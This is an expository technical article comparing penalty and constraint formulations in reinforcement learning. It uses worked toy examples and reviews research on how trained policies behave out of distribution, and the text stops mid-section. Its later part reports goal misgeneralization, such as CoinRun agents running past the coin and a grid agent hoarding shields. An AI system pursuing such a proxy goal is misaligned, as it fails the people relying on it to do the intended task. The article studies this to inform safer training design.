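# Constraints and penalties that share a training optimum: how the resulting policies behave out of distribution

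## Prices, limits and three ways to test a trained policy

Machine learning designers often want a system to do a task well while keeping some harm low. A delivery robot should be quick and rarely bump into people, and a language model should be helpful and rarely give dangerous advice. Designers have two standard ways to train for low harm. With a penalty, they subtract a set amount from the system's score for each unit of harm. With a constraint, they set a limit on the harm and train the system to get the best score it can within that limit. In many problems, the designer can match the penalty and the limit so that both have the same best solution in training. It is less clear whether the two trained systems still behave alike when conditions change or when they are trained further.

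Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by acting and receiving scores. A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the system observes to what it does. *Reward* is the score that training pushes up. *Cost* is the measured quantity the designer wants to limit, and it goes in a separate column from the reward. The standard model with both columns is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). In the version that Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, use, an agent observes a state, takes an action, collects a reward and a cost, and moves to a new state, until the episode ends. Write R for a policy's expected total reward over an episode and C for its expected total cost. The two formulations are then:

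- constraint: maximize R, subject to C ≤ d
- fixed penalty: maximize R − λC

The designer picks the limit d in one case and the coefficient λ in the other. (C is an average, so a policy can satisfy the constraint and still overshoot in single episodes. In one of Kwon and colleagues' tests, with a simulated running robot and a hidden speed limit, their method had a lower mean cost than its rival and yet went over budget in 15.8% of episodes, against 12.3%.)

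The Lagrangian, R − λ(C − d), connects the constrained problem to the penalized one, and λ is called the *multiplier*. For a constant λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so maximizing the Lagrangian is equivalent to maximizing the penalized objective. The *Lagrangian method* instead adjusts λ during training, raising it while cost exceeds the limit and lowering it, never below zero, while cost is under the limit. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, points out that fixed penalization is this procedure with the multiplier's step size set to zero. The multiplier's value at the constrained optimum, λ*, is the natural candidate for a matching fixed price.

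### A vehicle with a price on speed, and one with a limit

Suppose a vehicle's policy is a single number, its speed x ≥ 0. At speed x it earns a reward of 10x − x²/2 and incurs a cost of x. The reward increases with speed at a rate of 10 − x, so without a penalty or constraint the vehicle settles at a speed of 10.

Under the limit x ≤ 4, the best permitted speed is 4, because reward is still increasing there. The constraint is *binding*, meaning that cost is at the limit. If the best speed without the limit were below 4, the constraint would be *slack* and its multiplier would be zero. A fixed penalty of 6 per unit of cost leads to the same speed. The objective becomes 10x − x²/2 − 6x, and its slope, 10 − x − 6, is zero at x = 4. The penalty of 6 equals λ*, the slope of the reward at the limit (10 − 4). The limit and the penalty give the same speed here because the reward curve bends downward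 and the cost is a straight line; with other shapes, the match can fail.

Then change the world, carry over the old limit and the old coefficient, and solve each problem again.

| Environment | Speed under the limit (cost ≤ 4) | Speed under the penalty (λ = 6) | Cost under the limit | Cost under the penalty | λ that would now match the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: reward 10x − x²/2, cost x | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
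| Reward slope rises: 13x − x²/2 | 4 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Reward slope falls: 7x − x²/2 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Cost per unit of speed doubles: 2x | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Let the reward at speed x be ax − x²/2 and the cost be kx. The penalty gives x = a − 6k, or zero if that is negative. The limit gives x = 4/k, or a if that is smaller. When a increases, the penalized vehicle's speed rises by the same amount, while the limited vehicle's speed doesn't change. When k doubles from 1 to 2, the penalty per unit of speed becomes 12, which exceeds the initial reward slope of 10, so the penalized vehicle stops. The limited vehicle halves its speed and keeps its cost at 4.

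Which of them is safer? If safer means lower cost, then the limit is safer in the second row of the table and the penalty is safer in the third and fourth. The limit has a failure of its own, too. Suppose the new environment adds a flat cost of 5 that has nothing to do with speed. The penalized vehicle still drives at 4, since a constant does not alter the slope of its objective. The limited vehicle now has an impossible problem, because even parked it incurs 5. A Lagrangian method would push the multiplier up without end and leave the vehicle parked and still over the limit. (Ramirez and colleagues note that a multiplier that never stops growing is often a sign of exactly this.)

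Economists have studied the same structure, with a pollution tax as the price and an emissions cap as the limit. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) showed that a planner who knows everything can get the same result by setting the right price or ordering the right quantity. The two differ when the planner has to fix one of them before learning the actual costs and benefits. In one of Weitzman's examples, an emergency rescue needs a certain number of airplane flights. Ordering the flights may waste money, but setting a price per flight leaves the number uncertain, and too few would be a disaster. Weitzman's *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing* (2018) later summarized the result, which is that the price is the better instrument when the marginal benefit of cutting pollution is flatter than the marginal cost, and the quantity is better when it is steeper.

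The same condition applies to the vehicle, and it shows that the policy with the lower cost is not always better. Suppose the true harm of one more unit of speed is 6 at speed 4, and this marginal harm rises by h for each unit of speed above 4. When the reward slope rises from 10 to 13, the ideal speed, which balances reward against true harm, becomes 4 + 3/(1 + h). The penalized vehicle goes 7, which is too fast by 3h/(1 + h), while the limited vehicle stays at 4, which is too slow by 3/(1 + h). The penalized vehicle is therefore closer to the ideal speed whenever h is below 1. If h = 0, the marginal harm is 6 at every speed, and 7 is the ideal speed. If h is large, say because a crash becomes likely just past 4, the limit is nearly right. Ramirez and colleagues make a similar practical distinction, in which penalties suit soft preferences and constraints suit non-negotiable requirements.

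Reinforcement-learning experiments also show, though less precisely, that the penalty coefficient needed to meet a constraint depends on the environment. In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018), tasks in which the agent could earn more reward needed a larger fixed coefficient to meet the constraint, much as the vehicle needs 9 instead of 6 when the slope rises to 13. In *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), on a simulated running task called Ant-Circle, a coefficient of 1 gave policies with massive costs, and a coefficient of 5 gave policies that never learned to earn any reward. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) set a minimum speed. Fixed coefficients generally produced speeds above that target, and the constrained version came closer to it. None of these comparisons first matched the two formulations at a shared optimum and then moved both to a new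 environment. They support the narrower claim that the level of cost a given coefficient produces depends on the task.

There is a theoretical reason to expect this. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) observe in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that the coefficients that bring the penalized problem close to the constrained one depend on the transition probabilities, the rules by which actions lead to new states. If those rules change, the old coefficients may be wrong even if reward and cost keep their definitions. Ramirez and colleagues infer that coefficients rarely transfer across tasks, and that limits transfer more naturally because they are in the units of the quantity being limited. That seems right, but a designer might still choose a different limit for the new environment.

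### Frozen, re-optimized or trained further

Each problem in the table was solved again after the change. The vehicle example is therefore a *re-optimization test*, in which we keep the old coefficient or the old limit and train a new policy in the new environment. This test compares the two instructions. It doesn't show how two policies trained before the change would behave after it, though the two questions are easy to confuse.

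A *frozen-policy test* compares the policies by running them in the new conditions with no further training. Training set the speed of both vehicles to 4, so both drive at 4 whatever happens to the reward. If the cost per unit of speed doubles, both incur a cost of 8. That is twice the cost limit of 4 under which one of the vehicles trained, but its policy can't detect the violation because the limit was part of the training problem and not part of the policy.

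A *continued-training test* trains the existing policy further, with the penalty or constraint either kept or removed. Suppose both vehicles start at 4 and the reward slope is raised to 13, with the penalty kept on one vehicle and a Lagrangian method, with its multiplier at 6, kept on the other. The slope of the training objective is now 13 − 4 − 6 = 3 for both, so both begin to speed up equally. Their speeds diverge only as the multiplier rises from 6 toward 9, which brings the limited vehicle back to 4 if the procedure converges, while the penalized one continues to 7. The result therefore depends on how long training runs. If the designer instead leaves the environment unchanged and removes the penalty from one vehicle and the constraint from the other, both have only the reward slope of 6 at speed 4, and both climb to 10.

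The same change in the world can thus produce a large difference, no difference, or a difference that takes time to appear, depending on the test. The result also depends on what changes. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) complain that people call methods robust to *distribution shift* (a difference between the situations a system saw in training and those it meets afterwards) without saying what shifted. They list five things that can shift: the starting states, how the agent observes the world, how its chosen actions are carried out, the dynamics, and the reward. Situations that differ from training in these ways are *out of distribution*. Their framework also scores the immediate effect of a shift separately from later adaptation, much like the division between frozen-policy and continued-training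 tests. Across the published benchmarks they reviewed and their own gridworld experiments, the ranking of methods varied with the component that changed, and no method was best under every kind of shift. A comparison of penalties with constraints under one kind of shift should therefore not be assumed to hold under the others.

### Where a difference can come from

As with the frozen vehicle, any two frozen policies that agree on every possible input behave identically in any environment, whatever objective produced them. For a policy that acts at random, "agree" means giving every action the same probability. For a policy with memory, the input includes the history. So saying that constrained training generalizes differently from penalized training doesn't fully explain a difference in behavior. The difference has to come from inputs where training left the policy's behavior undetermined,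 from mechanisms that still run at deployment, or from new training.

**Inputs that training left undetermined.** If the vehicle has a road sensor but every road in training was dry, both objectives fix its speed on dry roads at 4 and leave its speed on wet roads open. Two networks with perfect training scores may drive at 2 and at 9 on a wet road. In a CMDP, a policy's expected reward and cost depend only on how often it takes each action in each state. As *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) notes in a proof, changing the distribution over actions in a state the policy never visits leaves those frequencies unchanged. Expected reward and cost therefore stay the same too, so the constrained and penalized problems each have a large family of optimal policies that differ in states they never visit during training. A shift that makes those states reachable exposes the differences.

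Supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples, has the same gap. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) treats it as true by definition that a training objective computed on in-domain data does not fully determine performance on out-of-distribution data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. Its experiments showed that such predictors can behave very differently in deployment.

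Which member of the family training produces depends on the network's architecture, the random starting weights, the order of the data, and the training procedure's tendency to prefer some solutions over others (its *implicit bias*). The choice between penalty and constraint could also affect the result by changing what the policy experiences during training. A Lagrangian method that starts its multiplier at zero lets the vehicle drive fast early on and slows it later, so it collects high-speed experience that a run with a large fixed penalty may never collect. But two runs with the same penalty and different random seeds can also behave differently on wet roads, so a difference between one penalized policy and one constrained policy shows very little without a measure of how much policies differ within each group.

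Some systems keep adjusting a multiplier after the network's weights are frozen. In Kwon and colleagues' system, the multiplier is separate from the network's training objective. It starts at zero, rises after an episode whose cost exceeds the budget, and falls after one whose cost is below it. A higher multiplier makes actions with high predicted cost less likely in the next episode. Compared with holding the multiplier at zero, updating it lowered the rate of budget violations in all five of their environments, but it did not guarantee that the policy would stay within budget. With Ant, a simulated walking robot, violations fell from 21.0% to 18.4% of episodes while the average excess over budget rose from 1.56 to 2.23. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues make the multiplier an input to the policy, train the policy to act under many multiplier values, and keep updating the multiplier during execution.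 Their guarantee of meeting the constraints applies to the behavior produced while the updates continue, and not to a policy fixed at whatever multiplier value it had when the updates stopped.

A policy can also have simpler components attached. An *action mask* gives forbidden actions zero probability before the policy chooses, and a *shield* checks the chosen action and blocks or replaces it if it is unsafe. When any of these components is attached, the comparison should cover the whole system, because comparing a constrained system with its shield on to a penalized network alone mostly tests the shield.

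During **new training**, the old objective can matter directly, because the coefficient or the limit may still be part of the problem, as it was for the vehicle that stopped at 7 and the one that came back to 4. Two networks can also compute exactly the same function with different weights. They will behave identically as long as both stay frozen, but because the next training step depends on the weights, the same further training on the same data may change them differently.

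## When a penalty and a constraint have the same optimum

A fixed penalty could stand in for the vehicle's speed limit only because of the shapes of its reward and cost. Optimization theory gives the general condition. Its usual convention is to minimize a loss instead of maximizing a reward, so let x be whatever the designer can adjust (a speed, or the weights of a network), f(x) the loss and g(x) the cost. With the limit g(x) ≤ ε, the Lagrangian becomes

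f(x) + λ(g(x) − ε), with λ ≥ 0.

At a constrained minimum x*, under mild conditions, there is a multiplier λ* that makes the slope of the Lagrangian zero. This means that, to first order, λ* times the increase in the constraint function g offsets any reduction in the loss f from a small move. If f and g are both *convex*, meaning that a straight line between two points on the graph never dips below the graph, then f + λ*g is convex too. A convex function has its lowest value wherever its slope is zero, so x* also minimizes the penalized objective f + λ*g. If f is strictly convex (its graph has no straight stretches), x* is the only minimizer. Ramirez and colleagues give this proof as the justification for fixed penalties, but point out that the designer has to know λ*, which usually means having solved the constrained problem already, and that the problem has to be convex, which neural-network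 training rarely is.

When a constraint is slack at the training optimum x*, a small move in any direction stays within the limit. None of these moves can lower the loss, because x* is the minimum, so the slope of the loss at x* is zero and so is the constraint's multiplier. The matching penalty coefficient is therefore zero, which is the same as having no penalty. The two formulations share an optimum until the environment changes enough for the limit to bind. If the designer retrains both systems in the new environment, the constrained system stops at the limit, while the other exceeds it because it has no penalty.

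### A limit that no price can reproduce

Ramirez and colleagues work through a small nonconvex problem: minimize cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε, with x between 0 and π/2 and ε between 0 and 1. As x grows, the loss cos x falls and sin x rises, so the best permitted x is the largest one, x* = arcsin ε, where the constraint binds. The slope of the Lagrangian is −sin x + λ cos x, which is zero at x* when λ equals λ* = ε/√(1 − ε²). With ε = 0.5, x* is π/6 (about 0.52), the loss is 0.87 and λ* is 0.58.

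The penalized problem is to minimize cos x + c sin x for some fixed coefficient c. The second derivative, −cos x − c sin x, is negative throughout the interior of the range, so the objective is concave and its minimum is at an endpoint. Its value is 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2. If c is below 1, the solution is π/2, the same as with no penalty. If c is above 1, the solution is x = 0, where the penalty is zero and the loss is as high as possible. At c = 1 the two endpoints tie. No coefficient gives arcsin ε, not even λ*. With ε = 0.5, λ* is about 0.58, and the penalized objective at x* is 1.15, its highest value on the range.

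The failure can be seen by plotting each x as a point, with its cost on the horizontal axis and its loss on the vertical. The points trace a quarter circle from (0, 1) to (1, 0). Minimizing loss plus c times cost is equivalent to sliding a line of slope −c toward the origin as far as it can go while still touching the curve. Because the quarter circle bulges away from the origin, the last point of contact is always one of its ends. In general, a weighted sum can reach only the points of a trade-off curve that lie on its *convex envelope*, the shape a string would take if pulled taut beneath the curve. Here the envelope is the chord between the two ends. A limit on cost can select any point on the curve, including those above the chord.

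A Lagrangian method can still find x*, although the plain version oscillates or gets stuck at an end of the range. With damped multiplier updates, which work like an added quadratic penalty on violations, Ramirez and colleagues recovered arcsin ε at every limit they tried, and the multiplier settled at λ*. If the designer then freezes the multiplier at λ*, drops the damping and continues training from that solution, x starts at the top of the hump, so a small push upward sends it to π/2 and a small push downward sends it to 0. Enforcing the limit and using its final multiplier as a fixed penalty weight therefore give different results from the same starting point.

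### Random policies and the duality gap

For any λ ≥ 0, the minimum of the Lagrangian is a lower bound on the best permitted loss, because the term λ(g(x) − ε) is zero or negative for every permitted x. The *duality gap* is the difference between the best permitted loss and the highest of these lower bounds. In the cosine problem with ε = 0.5, the highest bound is 0.5, at λ = 1, while the best permitted loss is 0.87.

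If the limit applies only to the average cost, though, the designer can randomize between x = 0 and x = π/2. Choosing each half the time gives an average cost and an average loss of 0.5. This mixture lies on the chord and closes the gap.

A CMDP has this freedom, since its limit is on expected cost and its policies may act at random. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the gap is zero if rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy has an expected cost strictly below the limit. The result isn't obvious, because expected reward is not a concave function of a policy's action probabilities. However, it is linear in how often the policy takes each action in each state, and any weighted average of two policies' frequencies can be produced by some policy. The best achievable reward is therefore a concave function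 of the permitted cost, so varying the penalty coefficient traces the same trade-off curve as varying the limit.

For neural networks the result is approximate. Paternain and colleagues bound the gap by a quantity proportional to the network's worst-case error in representing an arbitrary policy. They add that commonly used networks often output only the mean of an action distribution, and sometimes its variance, so they are not universal in the sense the bound requires. For example, a bell curve can't represent a policy that chooses with equal probability between two very different speeds. In their gridworld test, where an agent had to avoid an unsafe bridge, the gap widened as they made the policy's representation coarser.

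Even an exact zero gap only equates two numbers, the best constrained reward and the maximum of the Lagrangian at λ*. The policies can still be very different. Take a single decision between two actions:

- risky: reward 1, cost 1
- safe: reward 0, cost 0

The limit on expected cost is 0.25. If p is the probability of the risky action, then expected reward and expected cost are both p, so the constrained optimum is p = 0.25. The penalized objective is p − λp, or (1 − λ)p. Its maximum is at p = 1 when λ is below 1 and at p = 0 when λ is above 1. At λ = 1 the objective is zero for every p, so all mixtures are optimal. The duality gap is zero, since at λ = 1 the Lagrangian, p − (p − 0.25), equals 0.25 for every p, which matches the expected reward at the constrained optimum. But a designer who trains with this optimal coefficient could still get a policy that always takes the risk, one that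 never does, or anything in between.

A small change in the reward also breaks the tie. With the coefficient still at 1, the penalized optimum is always to take the risky action if its reward rises to 1.01, and never to take it if the reward falls to 0.99. The constrained optimum is 25% in both cases.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that every constrained optimum maximizes the Lagrangian at λ*, but the maximizers may also include many other policies, some of which violate the constraint. In their example, an agent moves among three places and must spend at least a third of its time at each of two of them, and as much time as possible at the third place. Choosing evenly between the two moves available at each place solves the problem. With fixed weights on the two requirements, the optimal agent either stays forever at one of the two required places or spends half its time at the third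 place, unless both weights are exactly 1, in which case every policy is optimal. They expect such ties to be widespread because constrained problems often need a random policy, while a penalized problem always has at least one deterministic optimum. When the constrained problem does need a random policy, that policy must tie with a deterministic one at λ*.

### The scalarization fallacy

To *scalarize* is to combine several quantities into one number, as a fixed penalty does with reward and cost. *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the idea that one can solve a constrained problem by finding the optimal multipliers, building them into a single reward and solving the resulting unconstrained problem. It makes an exception for limits close to the lowest or highest attainable cost. The two-action case fits this exception when the limit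 is 0, since any coefficient above 1 then gives the constrained optimum, and small changes in reward don't alter it. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) studies which penalty sizes make the penalized solution both safe and optimal among safe solutions in a control problem of this kind, with a constant penalty for reaching a failure state.

At intermediate limits, the policy also flips between extremes during training. Moskovitz and colleagues trained a simulated figure to walk while keeping its height below a limit. Learning looked smooth when averaged over several runs, but in a single run the figure alternated between walking normally and lying on the ground.

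*Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that is directly relevant to distribution shift. An agent starts in a left-hand state with probability 3/4 and otherwise in a right-hand state, and in the simplest version only its first action counts. In the right-hand state, every action earns 1 unit of reward and 1 unit of safety credit. In the left-hand state, the agent can stay, which earns no reward or credit, or move right, which earns 1 unit of reward and loses 1 unit of credit. Expected credit must not fall below zero. The only optimal policy moves right from the left-hand state with probability 1/3, so that the expected credit lost there equals the expected credit earned from right-hand starts.

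Suppose the agent now starts on the left 90% of the time. Less credit is available, so the new optimal constrained policy moves right from there only one time in nine, even though the left-hand state itself has not changed. Under a fixed penalty, moving right from that state is worth 1 − λ regardless of how often the agent starts there, so a penalized agent has no reason to change its behavior. Ding and colleagues note that an ordinary decision process has a single policy that is optimal from every starting state, while the optimal policy in a constrained one can depend on how often each starting state occurs. A re-optimization test that changes only the starting frequencies can therefore change a constrained agent's behavior in states that stayed the same. In a frozen-policy test, the old constrained policy would still move right a third of the time, and its expected credit would fall to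 −0.2, which violates the limit it was trained under.

### What makes the shared optimum unique

The ties arise because the objective is linear in p. Making it strictly concave, so that its graph curves downward everywhere, removes them. A common way to do so in reinforcement learning is an *entropy* bonus, which rewards a policy for spreading its probability over several actions. With a bonus of weight τ, the penalized objective in the two-action case becomes (r − λ)p + τH(p), where r is the risky action's reward and H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). It has a single maximum:

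p = 1 / (1 + exp((λ − r)/τ)).

For r = 1 and τ = 0.1, the coefficient that gives p = 0.25 is λ = 1 + 0.1 × ln 3, or about 1.11. This is also λ* for the constrained problem with the same bonus, so the two problems now have the same unique optimum. In the next table, r changes while the coefficients and the limit stay fixed.

| Reward of the risky action | Limit of 0.25 (with or without the bonus) | Penalty of 1, no bonus | Penalty of 1.11, with the bonus |
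|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 25% risky | 0% | 11% |
| 0.99 | 25% | 0% | 23% |
| 1.00 | 25% | any share | 25% |
| 1.01 | 25% | 100% | 27% |
| 1.10 | 25% | 100% | 48% |

With the bonus, the penalized policy's risky share changes gradually instead of jumping, but the policy still moves away from the constrained one as the reward changes. A smaller τ makes the change steeper. With τ = 0.01 and the coefficient matched again, raising the reward from 1.00 to 1.01 increases the risky share from 25% to 48%.

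Ding and colleagues prove a more general version for CMDPs. Adding an entropy-like bonus for the policy and a small quadratic term in the multiplier leaves a single optimal pair of policy and multiplier. This solution only approximates that of the original problem, with an error that shrinks as the added terms shrink. The bonus also does not determine what the policy does in states that become reachable only after a shift.

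In language-model training, a KL term serves the same purpose by penalizing the model for moving away from the model it started as. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) study questions on which people reasonably disagree. They maximize reward minus a KL penalty, and require the mix of perspectives in the model's answers to stay within a set KL divergence of a target mix. They show that, for any single prompt where this requirement binds and the tolerance is above zero, some penalty weight gives the same unique optimum. If the optimum without the requirement already meets it, that optimum doesn't change.

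Their formula for the optimal mix makes it easy to calculate how the two policies behave when their optima no longer match. Suppose ordinary training would lead to a 90:10 split between two perspectives and the target is 50:50. If the penalty weights these two splits equally, the penalized optimum has odds of √9 = 3, a 75:25 split. The constrained optimum is also 75:25 if the tolerance is set to match. If the reward then changes so that ordinary training would give 99:1, the penalized split moves to about 91:9, while the constrained split stays at 75:25. The matching weight may also depend on the prompt. When Dierking and colleagues train one model on many prompts, they use a single weight for all of them, which won't in general reproduce the same tolerance on every prompt.

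### Penalties on violations alone

The penalties so far apply to all cost, including cost within the limit. A designer can instead penalize only the excess. In the two-action case, the objective is then p − κ·max(0, p − 0.25), with coefficient κ. Up to p = 0.25 the penalty is zero, so the objective increases with p. Beyond 0.25, each additional unit of p adds 1 to the reward and κ to the penalty. If κ is above 1, the only optimum is p = 0.25, the same as under the constraint. Such a penalty is *exact*, meaning it reproduces the constrained solution at a finite coefficient.

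*Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) proves a result of this kind for the constrained problem that its algorithm solves at each policy update. The proof requires a penalty coefficient at least as large as the largest Lagrange multiplier. The two-action case shows that the coefficient should be strictly larger, because the multiplier there is 1 and at κ = 1 every p from 0.25 to 1 gives the same score.

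Other penalties on violations match the constrained optimum only as their coefficient goes to infinity. If the penalty is (κ/2) times the squared excess, the optimum is p = 0.25 + 1/κ, which is 0.35 for κ = 10 and 0.26 for κ = 100. A squared penalty is nearly flat just past the cost limit, so a small violation always gains more reward than it loses to the penalty. A logarithmic barrier grows without bound as cost approaches the limit from below, so its optimum leaves some of the allowed cost unused.

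An exact penalty also behaves like a constraint when the reward changes, up to a point. With κ = 2, the optimum stays at 0.25 for any risky reward between 0 and 2, because the objective still contains that limit. Above 2, the optimum jumps to 1. For re-optimization, whether the training problem contains the limit therefore matters more than whether the designer calls the extra term a penalty. Ramirez and colleagues make the same distinction when they exempt penalties on violations from their criticism.

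Choosing a very large κ to be safe has drawbacks. Zhang and colleagues replace an unknown distribution over future states with the one from their current policy, and the resulting worst-case error grows in proportion to κ. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, also object that penalty methods need carefully tuned and often large coefficients, without which policies are either too cautious or keep breaking the limit. Their algorithm adds a squared penalty on violations but keeps the constraint and its multiplier. The added term and its slope are both zero wherever the policy stays within the limit, so the solutions of the standard optimality conditions don't change. The term affects how quickly training returns to the limit after a violation.

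### The case for using constraints by default

Ramirez and colleagues argue that a fixed penalty on cost is usually the wrong default for non-negotiable requirements. Their first argument is the cosine problem, in which a penalized solution may not solve the constrained problem at any coefficient. It is hard to know how often this matters in large networks because, as they say, checking whether the trade-off curve has a dent near the limit would require solving the constrained problem first.

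Their second argument is about tuning. In one experiment they wanted an image classifier that used at most half of its weights. They needed seven full training runs to find a penalty that brought the network to 50.5%, which was within their tolerance. They say overshooting the target hurts performance, but the effect here was tiny. Training accuracy was 99.97% with a quarter of the weights and 99.99% with half.

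In a second, more telling experiment, a linear classifier had to assign an average probability of at least 70% to one of two classes. None of 20 penalty coefficients, spread over six orders of magnitude, gave 70%. The largest coefficient that fell short gave 54%, and the next one gave 75%. A Lagrangian method that used the same 20 values as its multiplier step sizes reached the target with 15 of them. It also had 84% accuracy, against 74% for the penalty that came closest. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might well find a coefficient that works, so the experiment shows that tuning is difficult, not that a match is impossible. Both experiments compare how easily each method reaches a chosen constraint level. They report results only on the training data, so neither tests behavior on shifted data.

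The last argument for constraints is that they make it easier to hold developers accountable. A limit is a public claim about the system that someone can check. Raising the limit is a visible decision, whereas lowering a penalty coefficient relaxes the requirement just as much but can look like routine tuning. Under a penalty, a language model that should never give unsafe answers might end up giving a few in exchange for slightly more helpfulness, without anyone having written down that trade. This argument seems the strongest of the three because it holds even where the two optima match exactly, but it concerns oversight and doesn't predict how the trained model will behave.

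Ramirez and colleagues favor constraints, but they concede that fixed penalties fit into standard training code and often give acceptable results with moderate tuning. They also concede that constrained training can oscillate or diverge, particularly when the system must estimate its cost from small batches of data, and that the remedies add settings to tune. They reply that a penalized objective is just as noisy and non-convex, and that using one only moves the difficulty into choosing the coefficient. They claim no advantage for either method on unseen data. A model that meets its limit in training may exceed it once deployed, and a requirement enforced through a penalty need not generalize any better.

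## CoinRun agents and repeated BERT runs: equal training scores, different behavior on new inputs

The classic experiments on models that score alike in training but behave differently on new inputs date from 2019 to 2022. They held the objective fixed and tested frozen models in new conditions, so they show how much behavior can vary under a single objective. None of them compared a constraint with a penalty.

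### A coin that was always at the end of the level

In CoinRun, a simple video game, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Reaching the coin earned 10 points, the only reward, and ended the episode. They then moved the coin to random reachable places and ran the agents with no further training. The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

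This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which a policy stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. The designers had specified the reward correctly, but "reach the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward did not favor either goal.

An agent that runs right will often hit the coin by accident, so it is hard to measure how often the agents ignore it. In *CoinRun* (2023), Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues repeated the experiment, and their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels with a moved coin. A program that only cycled through three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. They think the trained agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava, and they show it jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. Langosco and colleagues instead compared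 their trained agents with an agent that couldn't see the coin. The trained agents missed the coin somewhat less often, so it may have influenced them a little.

Langosco and colleagues also checked what the agents were heading for. They made the end wall permeable, and in all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. The agents' critic, a second network that estimates future reward during training, had learned a different substitute for the coin than the policy had. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and the coin had no discernible effect on them.

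Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made the agents miss it much less often during testing, and doing so in more levels reduced the misses further.

The original CoinRun training levels contained no evidence that could separate the two goals. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent whose training did contain such evidence, but too little of it. The agent moves around a grid, gaining 1 point per apple and losing 1 whenever a monster hits it, which amounts to a fixed penalty on attacks. It can also collect shields, which earn no points but destroy a monster on contact. In training episodes of 25 steps, monsters were almost always around, so collecting shields helped the agent avoid the penalty. In test episodes of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained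 on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes.

### Rare evidence and minimax regret

The coin experiment is still the standard illustration, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it to explain how models can draw the wrong lesson from training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) examines what share of training levels must distinguish the intended goal from a wrong one. It studies a mouse that should find cheese in a maze, where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. Suppose finding the cheese is worth 1 point and the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner then scores at least 0.99 on average, while a perfect mouse scores at most 1. If training can stop within 0.01 of the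 best score, it can produce either mouse. More generally, the paper's first theorem shows that when rewards are scaled between 0 and 1, an approximately optimal policy can pursue the wrong goal whenever the share of levels that distinguish the goals is no larger than the allowed shortfall from the best score.

*Minimax-regret training* optimizes for the worst case instead of the average. An adversary chooses the levels with the largest regret, which is the gap between the policy's score and the best achievable score, and the policy trains on those levels. The corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 1 in any maze where the cheese is not on its path, so a good adversary keeps choosing such mazes until the mouse learns to look for cheese. By the second theorem, a policy within ε of the minimax-regret optimum scores within ε of the best possible on any mixture of the available levels.

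Regret-based training helped, but unevenly. Across three maze tasks, ordinary training on random levels produced agents that pursued the wrong goal until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training in two tasks and 1% in the third. In CoinRun, 2% was enough to help, so no single threshold applies to every task. In the cheese-in-the-corner task, every regret-based method generalized correctly at 1%. In a harder task with keys and chests, one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training because its estimate of the best achievable score was wrong. With no distinguishing levels, the adversary had nothing to select unless it could edit existing levels into new ones that separated the goals. The approach also assumes that the reward is correct in the distinguishing levels.

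An agent's training history can affect its goal too. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given color and shape. Most agents trained on one object and then a second. Brown and Young then put pairs of objects in new mazes and recorded which one each agent reached first. Training hadn't required any particular choice, but the choices were fairly consistent. A single score per object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs. After training on the second goal, agents also kept favoring features of their first, even when the second goal didn't share them.

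The same might happen with behaviors a policy learns early in a Lagrangian run, while the multiplier is still near zero. This is only a conjecture, since Brown and Young changed the goal object between stages and never varied a penalty weight.

### The same recipe with a different random seed

A *random seed* is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the network's starting weights and the order of the training examples. Langosco and colleagues saw the same wrong goals across several seeds. In other experiments, the goal the agent pursues depends on the seed.

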